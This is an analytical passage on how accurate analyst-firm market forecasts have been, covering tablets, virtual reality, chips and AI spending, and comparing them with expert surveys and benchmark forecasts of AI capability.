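Every revision made the forecast worse, and by December it was 62% too high. But IDC was revising it because tablets were selling faster than expected, and responding to those sales made its near-term forecasts more accurate. Between June and December it raised its forecast for 2013 from 142.8 million tablets to 172.4 million, and it later counted about 217 million.

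About half of the increase in the 2016 forecast between June and December came from a higher starting point. IDC raised its estimate for 2012 by 14%, from 107.4 million to 122.3 million. It also raised the annual growth it expected after 2012 from about 20% to about 23%, which added another 12% over four years:

1.14 × 1.12 = 1.28

The higher starting point was justified, but the faster growth that was forecast didn't happen. Tablet shipments grew by an average of only about 5% a year from 2012 to 2016. They peaked in 2014 and then fell, as phones got bigger and people kept their old tablets.

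IDC's analysts did much better than a crude extrapolation of 2012's growth of about 72%, which would have put shipments past a billion by 2016. But they had a larger log error than a forecaster who assumed in December 2012 that shipments would stop growing. That forecaster would have predicted 122.3 million for 2016, which is 30% too low, a log error of −0.36.

### Markets that hardly existed

One of the largest errors among the cases here was IDC's forecast for virtual reality, which places the user in a simulated world, and augmented reality, which adds images to the real one. In August 2016, IDC forecast that revenue would grow from $5.2 billion that year to $162 billion in 2020. In late 2020, it put that year's spending at about $12 billion. The market had more than doubled in four years, but IDC's forecast was about 13 times its later estimate.

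Gartner made a smaller error of the same kind about connected devices, such as smart meters and networked sensors. In 2013 it predicted 26 billion of them by 2020, not counting computers, tablets and smartphones, and by 2015 it had cut this to 20.8 billion. The research firm IoT Analytics later counted about 11.7 billion. The two firms may have defined connected devices slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain why the 2013 forecast was more than twice the later count.

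IDC also made a famous series of forecasts for Itanium, an Intel processor for large servers. In 1997 it expected sales of Itanium systems to reach $38 billion in 2001. Intel didn't launch the chip until the middle of that year, and customers bought only a few thousand of the first systems. Influencer Relations reports that IDC revised its Itanium estimates downwards over four years, and notes that it is "not unusual" for forecasts to become more accurate in this way. But the later forecasts came too late for a client who had to choose a server in 1998.

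Sometimes there is no agreed outcome, but the forecasts themselves put a lower limit on the error. Giga and Gartner predicted that online trade between businesses would reach $4.4 trillion and $7.29 trillion by 2004. Assuming they meant the same thing by online trade, the log of the ratio between them is

ln(7.29/4.4) = 0.50

so at least one of them must have been wrong by 0.25 or more, or a factor of about 1.3. Both may have been much too high, since they made the forecasts during the dot-com boom.

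The choice of scope can determine whether a forecast was too high or too low. IDC forecast 214.6 million wearable devices for 2019 and eventually counted 336 million, so its forecast was far too low by that count. But about half of the devices counted were wireless earphones, a tiny category when IDC made the forecast. Without them, the total was about 166 million, and the forecast was 29% too high.

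Companies also tend to be too optimistic about their own new products. *Forecasting Methods for Marketing* (Armstrong, Brodie and McIntyre, 1987) cites a 1967 survey by Donald Tull that found a median error of 26% and a median optimistic bias of about 22%. These errors are much smaller than IDC's on virtual reality. A company about to launch a product has already chosen its price and can test it on customers, while IDC had to guess what people would pay for headsets that nobody had designed.

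### Products that already sold well

Forecasts for established products have often been too low during a boom. In June 2011, IDC predicted that 982 million smartphones would ship in 2015, but about 1.43 billion did. strategy+business' *Why Don't We Anticipate Hockey Sticks* reports that the International Energy Agency's solar power forecasts lagged the industry's growth for 15 years in a row. The agency is an intergovernmental body, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain its low forecasts.

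Shares of a market can be harder to forecast than its total. Tech Monitor reports that in 2011 IDC expected Microsoft's Windows Phone to overtake Apple's iPhone software by 2016. By the last quarter of 2016, Windows Phone had less than 1% of the market. IDC also cut its forecast of Apple's share of 2012 tablet shipments from 62.5% to 53.8% within a few months, because cheaper Android tablets were selling so well.

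A forecast for a product that has sold well for years can also be wrong because a rival takes its customers. IDC's forecast for NetWare in 1997 was 38% too high because companies were switching to Microsoft's Windows NT, which overtook NetWare that year. Computerworld reports that IDC had expected NT to gain ground but still ship 150,000 fewer units than NetWare.

Analysts often blame large misses on economic shocks, which is partly fair. In 1996 IDC expected information technology spending in Asia and the Pacific to grow by 16% over 1997 and 1998, but it fell by 26% during the Asian financial crisis, which the World Bank hadn't foreseen either. Computerworld attributes another of IDC's misses to the crisis and weak demand for PCs. IDC forecast in 1996 that world chip sales would reach $300 billion in two years, but they came to about $125 billion. Sales in 1996 were only about $132 billion,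 so they would have had to more than double to meet the forecast. The crisis can explain why sales fell slightly, but not why IDC expected such rapid growth.

Forecast errors are usually smaller when a product is mature and the year is nearly over. In September 2010 Gartner expected PC shipments to grow by 17% that year, and in November it cut this to 14%, a difference of less than 3% of the year's shipments (Elmer-DeWitt, 2010, *Gartner*). Forrester expected advertising spending to go flat in 2018, but it grew by 4.1% in the United States. Although Forrester was wrong about the direction, it got the size of the market almost right. Mature markets can still surprise analysts. Early in 2009 Gartner projected the "sharpest unit decline in history" for PCs, and later that year it reported the strongest growth rate in seven years.

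### A yearly contest for chip forecasts

The chip industry is a fairer test than a list of famous mistakes. Each year the consultancy Semiconductor Intelligence collects public forecasts of growth in world chip sales and awards a virtual prize to the most accurate. To qualify, a forecaster must publish between roughly November of the previous year and early March. All the forecasters are predicting the same number, which is measured by an industry body, World Semiconductor Trade Statistics.

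Semiconductor sales grew by 6.5% in 2020, and IHS Markit, a joint winner of that year's forecasting contest, had predicted 6%, according to Jewell (2021), in *Semiconductors up 6.5% in 2020, >10% in 2021?*. SemiWiki reports that sales grew by 26.2% in 2021, while most forecasts were between 8% and 14%. That year's winner, Malcolm Penn of Future Horizons, had predicted 18%. Sales grew by 25.6% in 2025 because of demand for AI, and IPMI's *Semiconductor Intelligence forecasts 30% semi growth this year* (2026) reports that nobody had predicted that growth.

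A miss in the growth rate sounds worse than the same miss in the size of the market. A forecaster who predicted 11% growth for 2021 missed more than half of the growth, but was only 12% too low about total sales:

1.11/1.262 = 0.88

That forecaster also did better than someone who assumed that 2020's growth of 6.5% would continue.

The prize goes to the closest forecast, which may be much more accurate than a typical one. If a dozen firms spread their guesses over a wide range, one will often be nearly right by luck. SemiWiki describes Penn as "a perennial optimist", and someone who always predicts high growth will tend to win in boom years. Semiconductor Intelligence also enters its own contest and came joint second for 2021.

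Underestimates have been common in recent boom years. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider's Strategic Forecast for 2025*, wrote that forecasters had been "hardly optimistic enough" about 2024, and Creative Strategies' *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* reports that 2024 memory chip sales beat a late-2023 forecast by 27%. Even in this well-measured market, whether a forecast was too low can depend on which products are counted. Hutcheson put 2024 growth at close to 29% for integrated circuits, while Jewell (2025), in *Semiconductor Market Uncertainty*, gives 19.1% for all semiconductors, so a forecast of 24% would have been too low by the first measure and too high by the second.

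### Error by horizon

The table below lists eleven of the forecasts above. It omits, among others, the forecasts for wearables, where the result depends on the scope, and for Asian spending, which fell in the same crisis as chip sales. It also omits the winning entries in the chip contest, which would make forecasters look too accurate, and the 2024 memory-chip forecast, which belongs to the AI boom. For 2021 chip sales, it uses the middle of the range that most forecasters gave.

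| Forecast | Time ahead | Log error |
|---|---|---|
| PCs in 2010 (Gartner) | 4 months | +0.03 |
| Tablets in 2011 (IDC) | 4 months | −0.13 |
| Chip sales in 2021 (most forecasters) | 1 year | −0.13 |
| Tablets in 2013 (IDC) | 1 year | −0.23 |
| NetWare in 1997 (IDC) | 1 year | +0.32 |
| US advertising in 2018 (Forrester) | 1 year | −0.04 |
| Chip sales in 1998 (IDC) | 2 years | +0.88 |
| Smartphones in 2015 (IDC) | 4 years | −0.38 |
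| Tablets in 2016 (IDC, December 2012) | 4 years | +0.48 |
| Virtual and augmented reality in 2020 (IDC) | 4 years | +2.60 |
| Connected devices in 2020 (Gartner) | 7 years | +0.80 |

The average absolute error is 0.15, or about 16%, for forecasts up to a year ahead. For longer forecasts, the median is 0.80, a factor of 2.2, and the large error for virtual reality makes the average higher. The short forecasts show almost no bias, with an average signed error of −0.03, but four of the five longer ones were too high.

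These averages probably overstate the typical error, because journalists and critics remember the worst forecasts. Suppose a firm publishes 1,000 unbiased five-year forecasts whose log errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4. Half would be within about 31% of the outcome, but about ten would be more than 2.5 times too high, enough for a critic to fill an article. About as many would be too low by the same factor, but critics have less of a story when a market grows faster than expected than when it never appears.

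The difference in accuracy between short-term and long-term forecasts is more trustworthy than the averages, because other evidence supports it. *Some historical evaluations of forecasting* reports that a 2012 study for the Tauri Group, a consultancy, checked 2,092 technology forecasts and found that short-term ones were more accurate than medium- and long-term ones. *The Accuracy of Business Week's Industry Outlook Survey* found that 80% of the magazine's one-year outlooks got an industry's general direction right. In all five industries the study examined, the magazine's specific forecasts were also more accurate on average than naive ones.

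Part of the reason is that errors build up. If a forecaster misjudges each year's growth by 0.13, and the mistakes are unrelated, the typical error after five years is

0.13 × √5 = 0.29

or about 34%. If the forecaster makes the same mistake every year, it is 0.65, and the forecast is wrong by a factor of 1.9. A mistaken belief about where a market is heading affects every year of the forecast, so the second calculation is probably closer to what happened with tablets and virtual reality.

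Armstrong and colleagues suggest another reason. They reviewed the research and found that expertise helped people estimate a market's current size but did little to improve their forecasts of change. Analyst firms are good at measuring this year's sales, and next year's sales depend mostly on those, but a five-year forecast for a new market depends almost entirely on change.

### How far one pattern fits

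Many of these cases fit a pattern in which analysts overestimate markets that barely exist, underestimate a real boom in its early years, and then overestimate again when they assume the boom will last. Virtual reality and connected devices fit the first part, and smartphones fit the second. Tablets fit the second and third, since IDC's December 2012 forecast was too low for 2013 and too high for 2016.

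The 1998 chip forecast also fits the last part, because world chip sales had nearly doubled between 1993 and 1995, shortly before IDC made it. NetWare doesn't fit, because it was an established product losing customers to a rival when IDC overestimated it. Solar power fits only if the early stage of a boom can last 15 years. The pattern is hard to use for correcting forecasts, because people can usually tell which stage a market was in only afterwards. A reader who noticed in 2012 that IDC kept underestimating tablets might have raised its 2016 forecast further and made it less accurate. Raising the solar forecasts would have improved them year after year.

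The amount of growth in a forecast is known from the start and may be a better warning sign, because a forecast of enormous growth leaves much more room for the outcome to fall short. IDC forecast that the virtual reality market would grow 31-fold in four years. In December 2012, it forecast that tablet shipments would grow 2.3-fold, also over four years, and was wrong by far less.

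## AI spending forecasts and what they say about capability

Most AI market forecasts published before 2022 now look too low, but part of the apparent error arises because firms now count more products as AI. Even an accurate forecast of AI spending would be weak evidence about capability, unless the reader also knew how much computing power the money would buy and what researchers would do with it.

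### Forecasts made before ChatGPT

The easiest of these forecasts to score came from IDC. In October 2016 it expected revenue from "cognitive/AI systems" to grow from nearly $8 billion that year to more than $47 billion in 2020, according to Information Age's *Revenue for cognitive/AI systems to top $47 billion by 2020*. IDC was counting purchases by industries. Its press release on Business Wire put banking and retail at nearly $1.5 billion each in 2016. Axios reported a later IDC figure of $46 billion for 2020. In August 2020 IDC estimated that year's AI spending at $50.1 billion, so the log error of the 2016 forecast was

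ln(47/50.1) = −0.06

An error of 6% on a four-year forecast is unusually small for a new market, especially from the firm whose virtual reality forecast was 13 times too high. But IDC produced both the forecast and the later figure used to check it, and it published that figure four months before the end of 2020.

The same comparison for 2021 is much less clear. IDC (2017) forecast spending of $57.6 billion for that year. In August 2021 IDC put the year's spending at $85.3 billion in one product and at $342 billion in another, which also counted applications where AI was only a minor feature. The 2017 forecast was 32% or 83% too low, depending on which figure it is compared with.

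The market-research firm Tractica repeatedly raised its forecast of AI software revenue for 2025. In 2016 it expected $36.8 billion, in 2017 $59.8 billion, and soon afterwards $89.8 billion. It also raised its estimate of the 2016 market, from $0.64 billion to $1.4 billion and then $3.2 billion. The growth it expected from 2016 to 2025 therefore fell, from 57-fold to 43-fold and then 28-fold. The forecast more than doubled because Tractica raised its estimate of the existing market, even though it expected less growth.

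Gartner's older figures for AI software have the same problem. In November 2021 it forecast $62.5 billion for 2022, up 21%. Gartner's *Forecast Analysis* (2024) expected $297.9 billion by 2027 after five years of growth at 19.1%, which implies that the market in 2022 had been

297.9 / 1.191⁵ = $124 billion

The first forecast could have missed by that much only if AI software sales grew by about 140% in 2022. It's much more likely that Gartner widened its definition. It now expects $649 billion for 2027, more than twice the 2024 forecast, and nobody outside the firm can tell how much of that increase is growth. Of these forecasts, only IDC's for 2020 can be scored with much confidence.

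### Five vintages in fourteen months

In March 2025, Gartner (2025) forecast that spending on generative AI would reach $644 billion that year, most of it on devices. Its first detailed forecast for all AI spending followed in September. The table shows every public edition of that forecast since then, in billions of dollars. Clients usually received each edition some weeks before its public release.

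| Published | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,479 | 2,023 | none |
| January 2026 | 1,757 | 2,528 | 3,337 |
| May 2026 | 1,765 | 2,596 | 3,493 |
| September 2026 | about 1,787 | 2,671 | about 3,637 |
| November 2026 | about 1,800 | 2,746 | 4,050 |

The first three rows come from Gartner's press releases of September 2025, January 2026 and May 2026. Gibson (2026) reported the fourth edition in *AI spend soars to unprecedented levels*. *Gartner forecasts agentic AI will overtake chatbot spending by 2027* (Software Strategies Blog, 2026), a post on an industry analyst's blog, compares the client editions. The approximate figures follow from the changes and growth rates it reports.

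Gartner raised its forecast for every year in every edition. Between the first and last rows, the forecast rose by 22% for 2025, 36% for 2026 and 21% for 2027. Forecasts for years further ahead rose more. The 2029 forecast rose 30%, from $4.71 trillion in the December 2025 client edition to about $6.11 trillion in the October 2026 edition, while the 2026 forecast rose 9% over the same ten months. The 2030 forecast rose from $5.95 trillion to $7.01 trillion in one quarter, according to Software Strategies Blog.

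### Separating scope from surprise

The biggest revision for 2026 came between September and January, when the forecast rose by $505 billion. Over the same period Gartner also raised its figure for 2024, from $988 billion to $1,143.5 billion. That year had been over for months, so new demand can't explain the change. If the wider scope inflated 2026 by the same proportion, the September forecast on the new definition would have been

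2,023 × (1,143.5 / 987.9) = $2,342 billion

About $319 billion of the increase then came from the change in scope, and the remaining $186 billion, or 8%, was unexpected. The unexpected part is probably even smaller, because the new scope included AI cybersecurity, which Gartner expected to double in 2026. Over half of the increase came from AI services such as consulting, which went from $325 billion to $589 billion.

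The scope changed again in July, when Gartner created a category for AI agents and assistants and included consumer products in it. The category accounts for $30 billion of the 2026 total, according to EconoTimes' *Gartner Forecasts Global AI Spending Will Reach $4.05 Trillion in 2027* (2026). Gartner had previously counted part of this category as AI software, so the change can explain at most $30 billion of the later increases.

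The total also grows without any change in the written definition. The Next Platform's *Gartner Takes Another Stab At Forecasting AI Spending* points out that software and phones move into the AI total once their makers add AI functions, even minor ones. In the September 2025 forecast, smartphones that can run generative AI made up a fifth of all AI spending in 2025, and most of their buyers would presumably have bought a phone anyway.

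Gartner also counts some money twice in its total. Software Strategies Blog, citing a Gartner client note, reports that Gartner counts both the chip and the server containing it. John-David Lovelock, who leads the forecast, told the news site The Next Platform that it covers what both chip companies and server companies earn. In *Dicing, Slicing, And Augmenting Gartner’s AI Spending Forecast* (2025), The Next Platform instead took this to mean that the two don't overlap.

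Other firms define the AI market differently. For 2025, Fortune Business Insights valued it at $294 billion and MarketsandMarkets at $372 billion, compared with Gartner's $1.8 trillion. For 2026, Digital Applied (2026) contrasts Gartner's $2.59 trillion with an IDC figure of $487 billion and warns against combining them. A forecast for the size of "the AI market" therefore means very little without the name of the firm and the edition.

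Tracking spending categories that kept the same name is a better way to find real surprises. The table compares autumn 2025 forecasts for 2026 with the latest available forecasts for that year, in billions of dollars.

| Gartner's forecast for 2026 | Autumn 2025 | Most recent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-optimised servers | 330 | 528 | +60% |
| AI-optimised cloud infrastructure | 37.5 | 42.3 | +13% |
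| Generative AI models | 25.8 | 28.3 | +10% |
| All data-centre systems | 582 | 822 | +41% |

The cloud figure is from Gartner (2026) in August. The last row is the most useful, because a server is a data-centre system whether or not Gartner thinks it is for AI. In October 2025 Gartner (2025) expected spending on these systems to grow by 19% in 2026. By July it expected 62.5%, as IANS's *AI investments to drive global IT spending to $6.37 trillion* (2026) reported. Treating the July figure as the outcome gives a log error of

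ln(582/822) = −0.34

which is more than twice the average for one-year forecasts before the AI boom. Gartner also did worse than a simple rule. It thought data-centre spending had grown by 46.8% in 2025, and someone who extended that rate would have predicted $718 billion for 2026. That is 13% below the July figure, while Gartner's forecast was 29% below it. The rule did well because the boom continued, and it would do very badly in the year the boom ends.

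### Wall Street's estimates

Bank and brokerage analysts make narrower forecasts, covering the capital spending of the largest cloud companies, which build most of the data centres that AI runs on. The companies report this spending every quarter, so the forecasts are easier to check.

The estimates for 2023 weren't all too low. Analysts rely heavily on what companies tell them, and in late 2022 Meta told investors to expect at least $34 billion of capital spending in 2023, but it spent about $28 billion. The estimates for 2024 and 2025 fell well short. Goldman Sachs reported in late 2025 that analysts had begun each year expecting growth of about 20%, and that actual growth exceeded 50% both times, so their forecasts of total spending were too low by at least roughly 20%.

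Software Strategies Blog collects figures from the investment research firm I/O Fund that show how the estimates for 2025, in billions of dollars, changed during the year.

| Company | January 2025 estimate | September 2025 estimate | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 89.9 | 117.5 | −0.27 |
| Alphabet | 62.6 | 92.0 | −0.39 |
| Amazon | 96.4 | 125.0 | −0.26 |
| Meta | 52.3 | 71.0 | −0.31 |
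| Total | 301.2 | 405.5 | −0.30 |

The four companies spent roughly $410 billion, so the September estimates were nearly right. I/O Fund also mentions a $250 billion estimate from the start of the year, which would make the miss larger. The same boom made all four January estimates too low.

In January, the data-centre company Introl compiled projections that put the largest cloud companies' 2026 capital spending at $602 billion. By February, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft alone planned to spend about $650 billion. Nobody can fully check the January estimate until the companies publish their fourth-quarter results early next year.

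Wall Street's forecasts for 2025 missed by about as much as Gartner's forecast for data-centre systems in 2026, and in the same direction. This is some evidence that the boom was hard for everyone to predict.

### The $28 billion for models

Gartner expects the world to spend $28 billion on generative AI models in 2026 and $51 billion in 2027, according to the table in IT之家's *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026). But OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the main companies selling such models, will almost certainly have combined revenue of more than $28 billion in 2026.

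OpenAI said that its annualised revenue, a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025. Anthropic's was then about $9 billion, and in April 2026 the company announced that it had passed $30 billion. If neither company's revenue fell afterwards, OpenAI will earn at least $20 billion in 2026. Anthropic will have earned at least $2 billion in the first quarter, plus $22.5 billion over the rest of the year:

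20 + 2 + 22.5 = $44.5 billion

The definition can explain a gap this large. Much of OpenAI's revenue comes from ChatGPT subscriptions, which Gartner probably counts among agents and assistants. Adding that $30 billion category brings the total to $58 billion, well above the two companies' minimum. The Next Platform suspected that Gartner counted some of what developers pay for model access under AI services. Gartner's line also covers "end-user spending", so if a software company builds a coding assistant on a model it pays Anthropic for, the customer's payment may count as software.

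The definition explains the difference in growth rates less well. The two companies together earned about $18 billion in 2025, so even the minimum of $44.5 billion for 2026 would be growth of almost 150%. Gartner expects spending in its models category to grow by 117%. It raised its 2026 forecast to $32.6 billion in May but cut it to $28.3 billion in July, even though Anthropic's annualised revenue had more than tripled since December. The definition probably explains most of the gap, and underestimation some of it. Either way, the $28.3 billion forecast is a poor measure of what people pay for the most capable AI systems.

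### From dollars to capability

Gartner expects spending on AI-optimised servers to grow by 81%, from $527.6 billion in 2026 to $957.2 billion in 2027. A reader could not forecast capability from these figures without knowing what happens at several steps in between.

Prices come first. Gartner attributes part of the growth to "memflation", a rise in server prices caused by dearer memory chips. If the price of a server went up by 20%, 81% more money would buy only 51% more servers:

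1.81 / 1.2 = 1.51

Lovelock says demand for AI infrastructure is "inelastic" to memory prices, meaning buyers hardly reduce their orders when prices rise. Higher memory prices therefore increase spending without adding computing power. Gartner's public figures don't show how much of the upward revision for 2026 came from prices, so readers can't assume all of it reflects extra machines.

Newer chips usually do more calculations per dollar, so the same spending buys more computing power. The new machines also add to those already running, so growth in the total depends on how much companies already own. If they increase their purchases by 50%, their total computing power could grow by 60% if this year's purchases were 40% of what they own, or by 30% if this year's purchases were 20%. The machines also need electricity to run, and one estimate on Software Strategies Blog puts the shortfall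 in American data-centre capacity at more than 11 gigawatts.

Developers then have to divide the computing power between training new models and inference, which means running finished models for users. The blog also cites an estimate that inference took half of all AI computing power in 2025 and would take two thirds in 2026. If total computing power doubled over that period, the amount left for training would grow by only a third:

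2 × (1/3) / (1/2) = 1.33

Gartner's forecast doesn't list training separately. Lovelock told The Next Platform that it doesn't track what cloud companies do with their own servers, so when Google trains a model in its own data centre, only the hardware purchase appears. Inference can also raise capability, because many models solve harder problems with more computing per question. A falling training share therefore slows progress less than the calculation suggests.

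Better algorithms let developers get the same performance from less computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. A year of progress at that rate is equivalent to having 2.8 times as much computing power, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

The table combines these steps to estimate how much developers' effective computing power for training would grow from 2026's servers to 2027's. The uncertainty for spending is Gartner's recent forecast error for data-centre systems, and the uncertainty for algorithms comes from Epoch AI's range. The figures for computing power per dollar and the training share are illustrative assumptions.

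| Step | Multiplier | Could be wrong by a factor of | Running total | Running range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server spending | 1.81 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 to 2.5 |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.4 to 3.3 |
| Share used for training | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.1 to 3.4 |
| Better algorithms | 2.8 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 2.6 to 11.7 |

For independent errors, the logarithms of the factors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

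√(0.34² + 0.26² + 0.34² + 0.53²) = 0.76

which is a factor of about 2.1. The top of the range is about twice the bottom after the spending step and more than four times the bottom at the end. If all the errors went the same way, the final figure could be wrong by a factor of 4.3.

A perfect spending forecast would reduce the combined uncertainty only from a factor of 2.1 to 2.0, because most of the uncertainty comes from steps that analyst firms don't forecast. Algorithms also contribute more to the expected growth than spending does.

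The last step, from effective computing power to capability, is even harder to quantify. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that using ten times as much computing power for training reduced a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by about 11%. By that rule, 5.5 times as much would reduce loss by about 8%, and the range in the table would give reductions of 5% to 12%. An 8% lower loss doesn't show whether the model can debug a large program or find a flaw in a proof, which is what a user wants to know.

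### The best case for the link

The best argument for using spending forecasts is that AI progress has depended on rapidly growing computing power, and somebody has to pay for it. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the computing power used to train leading models grew by four to five times a year from 2010 to 2024, and that the cost of training them grew by about 2.4 times a year from 2016. Using 4.5 for the first figure, bigger budgets account for

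ln(2.4) / ln(4.5) = 58%

of the growth, measured in logarithms. Cheaper computing power and longer training runs account for most of the rest. Money also pays for the experiments that researchers use to find better algorithms, so the algorithm step in the table isn't fully independent of the spending step. A forecaster who learned that server spending would halve next year should expect slower progress a year or two later, even without knowing exactly how much slower.

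This argument supports paying attention to large changes in infrastructure spending, but it gives little reason to care about a 3% revision to the total, which might come from phones or consulting. It also doesn't make Gartner's forecast independent evidence that AI will improve. According to Software Strategies Blog, Gartner expects cloud companies to keep buying servers at high prices because they are convinced that models will keep improving through 2030. Citing the spending forecast as a reason to expect better models would therefore be circular.

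Funding for AI infrastructure may also run out. In September 2026 Gartner estimated that the owners of this infrastructure would need more than $14 trillion of revenue through 2032 to cover their costs and earn a 12% return, but expected them to get no more than $8 trillion. A company can spend for years without earning that return if its investors or the profits from its other businesses cover the shortfall. The growth in Gartner's forecast for 2028 and beyond therefore depends on continued funding at least as much as on what the technology can do.

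### Estimates of economic value

Consultancies and banks also estimate how much AI will add to the world economy, and people often quote these estimates alongside market forecasts. PwC expected $16 trillion by 2030 and McKinsey $13 trillion, according to Tech Brew's *Despite Tech Challenges, AI Is Not Experiencing a "Winter" in 2020* (2020). In 2023, McKinsey estimated that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year, and Goldman Sachs estimated that it could raise world output by 7%, or almost $7 trillion, over ten years.

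Nobody can test these scenarios yet. They estimate the benefits of using AI, which can be much larger or smaller than what people pay for it, and they assume a level of adoption as well as capability. Even in 2030, testing PwC's figure would require estimating how large the economy would have been without AI. McKinsey's range for generative AI is harder to test because it describes what the technology could add and has no target year.

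## Whether expert surveys and trend extrapolation do better

Analyst firms mostly forecast adoption and spending, so people who want to know what AI systems will be able to do usually ask AI researchers or extend a measured trend. Both methods address capability directly, but their forecasts in recent years have mostly been too low, sometimes by a great deal.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys. In 2016 it contacted everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 people, about a fifth, answered. In late 2023 it got answers from 2,778 authors at six venues, roughly 15% of those it contacted. People with strong views about AI may have been more willing to answer, though it's unclear which way that would bias the results.

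The main question was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by about 2060 in the 2022 survey. In the 2023 survey, after ChatGPT came out, the date was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey.

The wording of the question mattered even more. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to carry out every occupation, and the combined answer was 2116, 69 years after the 2047 date for every task. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than humans should also be able to do every occupation. Respondents' answers also implied later dates when AI Impacts named a year and asked for a probability than when it named a probability and asked for a year. Quoting 2047 without the question leaves out most of the uncertainty.

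The 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower milestones, some of which have now been reached or have passed their forecast date. Respondents expected AI to write simple Python programs, such as a sorting algorithm, by about 2024, and OpenAI's Codex could do this in 2021. They expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and chatbots could do this by about 2023. They also expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee by 2022, but no robot could do so by then.

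The largest errors were in mathematics. Respondents thought AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam, a contest for university students, in about 2050. About 25 years earlier than that, in November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best student had scored 90. Respondents also expected that AI would routinely choose and prove theorems good enough for top journals by about 2059. In December 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a famous open problem in topology. One result doesn't show that AI does this routinely, but this one is much harder than the typical journal paper.

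These examples may make the survey look worse than it is. In 2026, we can find an error in a forecast for 2050 only if the event has come early. If a milestone forecast for 2050 instead arrives in 2070, we can't count that error until after 2050. A fairer test uses only milestones whose forecast date has arrived. Of the three above that qualify, the programs and essays came early and the laundry robot was late.

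### Forecasts with fixed deadlines

Questions about a fixed date avoid this problem. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of several benchmarks, or standard AI tests, from people on the forecasting platform Hypermind. The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by the middle of 2022, but it reached 50.3%, a log error of

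ln(12.7/50.3) = −1.38

The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They expected the best model to score 57.1%, and it scored 67.5%. But they overestimated how well image-recognition systems would resist pictures altered to fool them.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 80 were experts on AI or other possible threats to humanity and 89 were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. They exchanged arguments for months and could revise their forecasts. The experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. The median dates they forecast for a gold were 2030 for the experts and 2035 for the superforecasters. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal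 standard in July 2025.

A common way to score such forecasts is to take the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

−ln(0.086) = 2.45 and −ln(0.023) = 3.77

A lower score is better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.69. The superforecasters' general forecasting skill didn't help them here. They also did worse than the experts on MATH, where they gave a 9.3% chance to the result that models reached by mid-2025, compared with the experts' 21.4%. On MMLU, the superforecasters gave 7.2% and the experts 25%.

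General pessimism about technology is a poor explanation, because participants in the same tournament expected the price of green hydrogen to fall faster than it did. The table lists the questions above whose deadlines have arrived. Where two groups made forecasts, it shows the experts' forecasts.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Python programs (2016 survey) | 2024 | 2021 | Too late |
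| High-school essays (2016 survey) | 2026 | about 2023 | Too late |
| Folding laundry (2016 survey) | 2022 | Not by 2022 | Too early |
| MATH in 2022 (Hypermind) | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low |
| MMLU in 2022 (Hypermind) | 57.1% | 67.5% | Too low |
| Resistance to altered images in 2022 (Hypermind) | A larger gain | A smaller gain | Too high |
| MATH in 2025 (tournament) | 21.4% chance of the score reached | Reached | Too low |
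| MMLU in 2025 (tournament) | 25% chance of the score reached | Reached | Too low |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 (tournament) | 8.6% chance | July 2025 | Too low |

In seven of the nine cases, forecasters expected too little progress or expected it too late. Those seven all concern language models or mathematics, and the other two concern robots and image recognition. The seven errors probably share one cause, the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models, so they are weak evidence of a lasting bias.

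The institute has since set up a standing panel of more than 300 experts. In its first results, published in 2025, the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize, and only one had been solved at the time. In 2026, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) guesses that the model was GPT-6.2 Astra or a close relative. A 60% chance by 2040 doesn't rule out 2026, but few people who gave that answer can have thought a solution likely so soon.

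Forecasters don't always underestimate AI capabilities, and a group that predicts them well can still be badly wrong about revenue. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts for the year from more than 400 people. Their median forecasts were close on several benchmarks, but they expected the leading AI developers to have about $16 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, and the actual figure was nearly twice that.

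### Trends in computing power and test scores

Trend extrapolation has produced both very good and very bad forecasts of training compute, the computing power that goes into training a model. In 2018 OpenAI found that the amount in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. AlphaGo Zero, a system that plays the board game Go, was the largest on its chart and dated from October 2017. At that rate, the largest run 31 months later would have used about 550 times as much:

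2^(31/3.4) = 556

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, used roughly twice as much computing power. OpenAI had measured a period in which developers went from using a few chips to using thousands, and they couldn't keep increasing the number that quickly.

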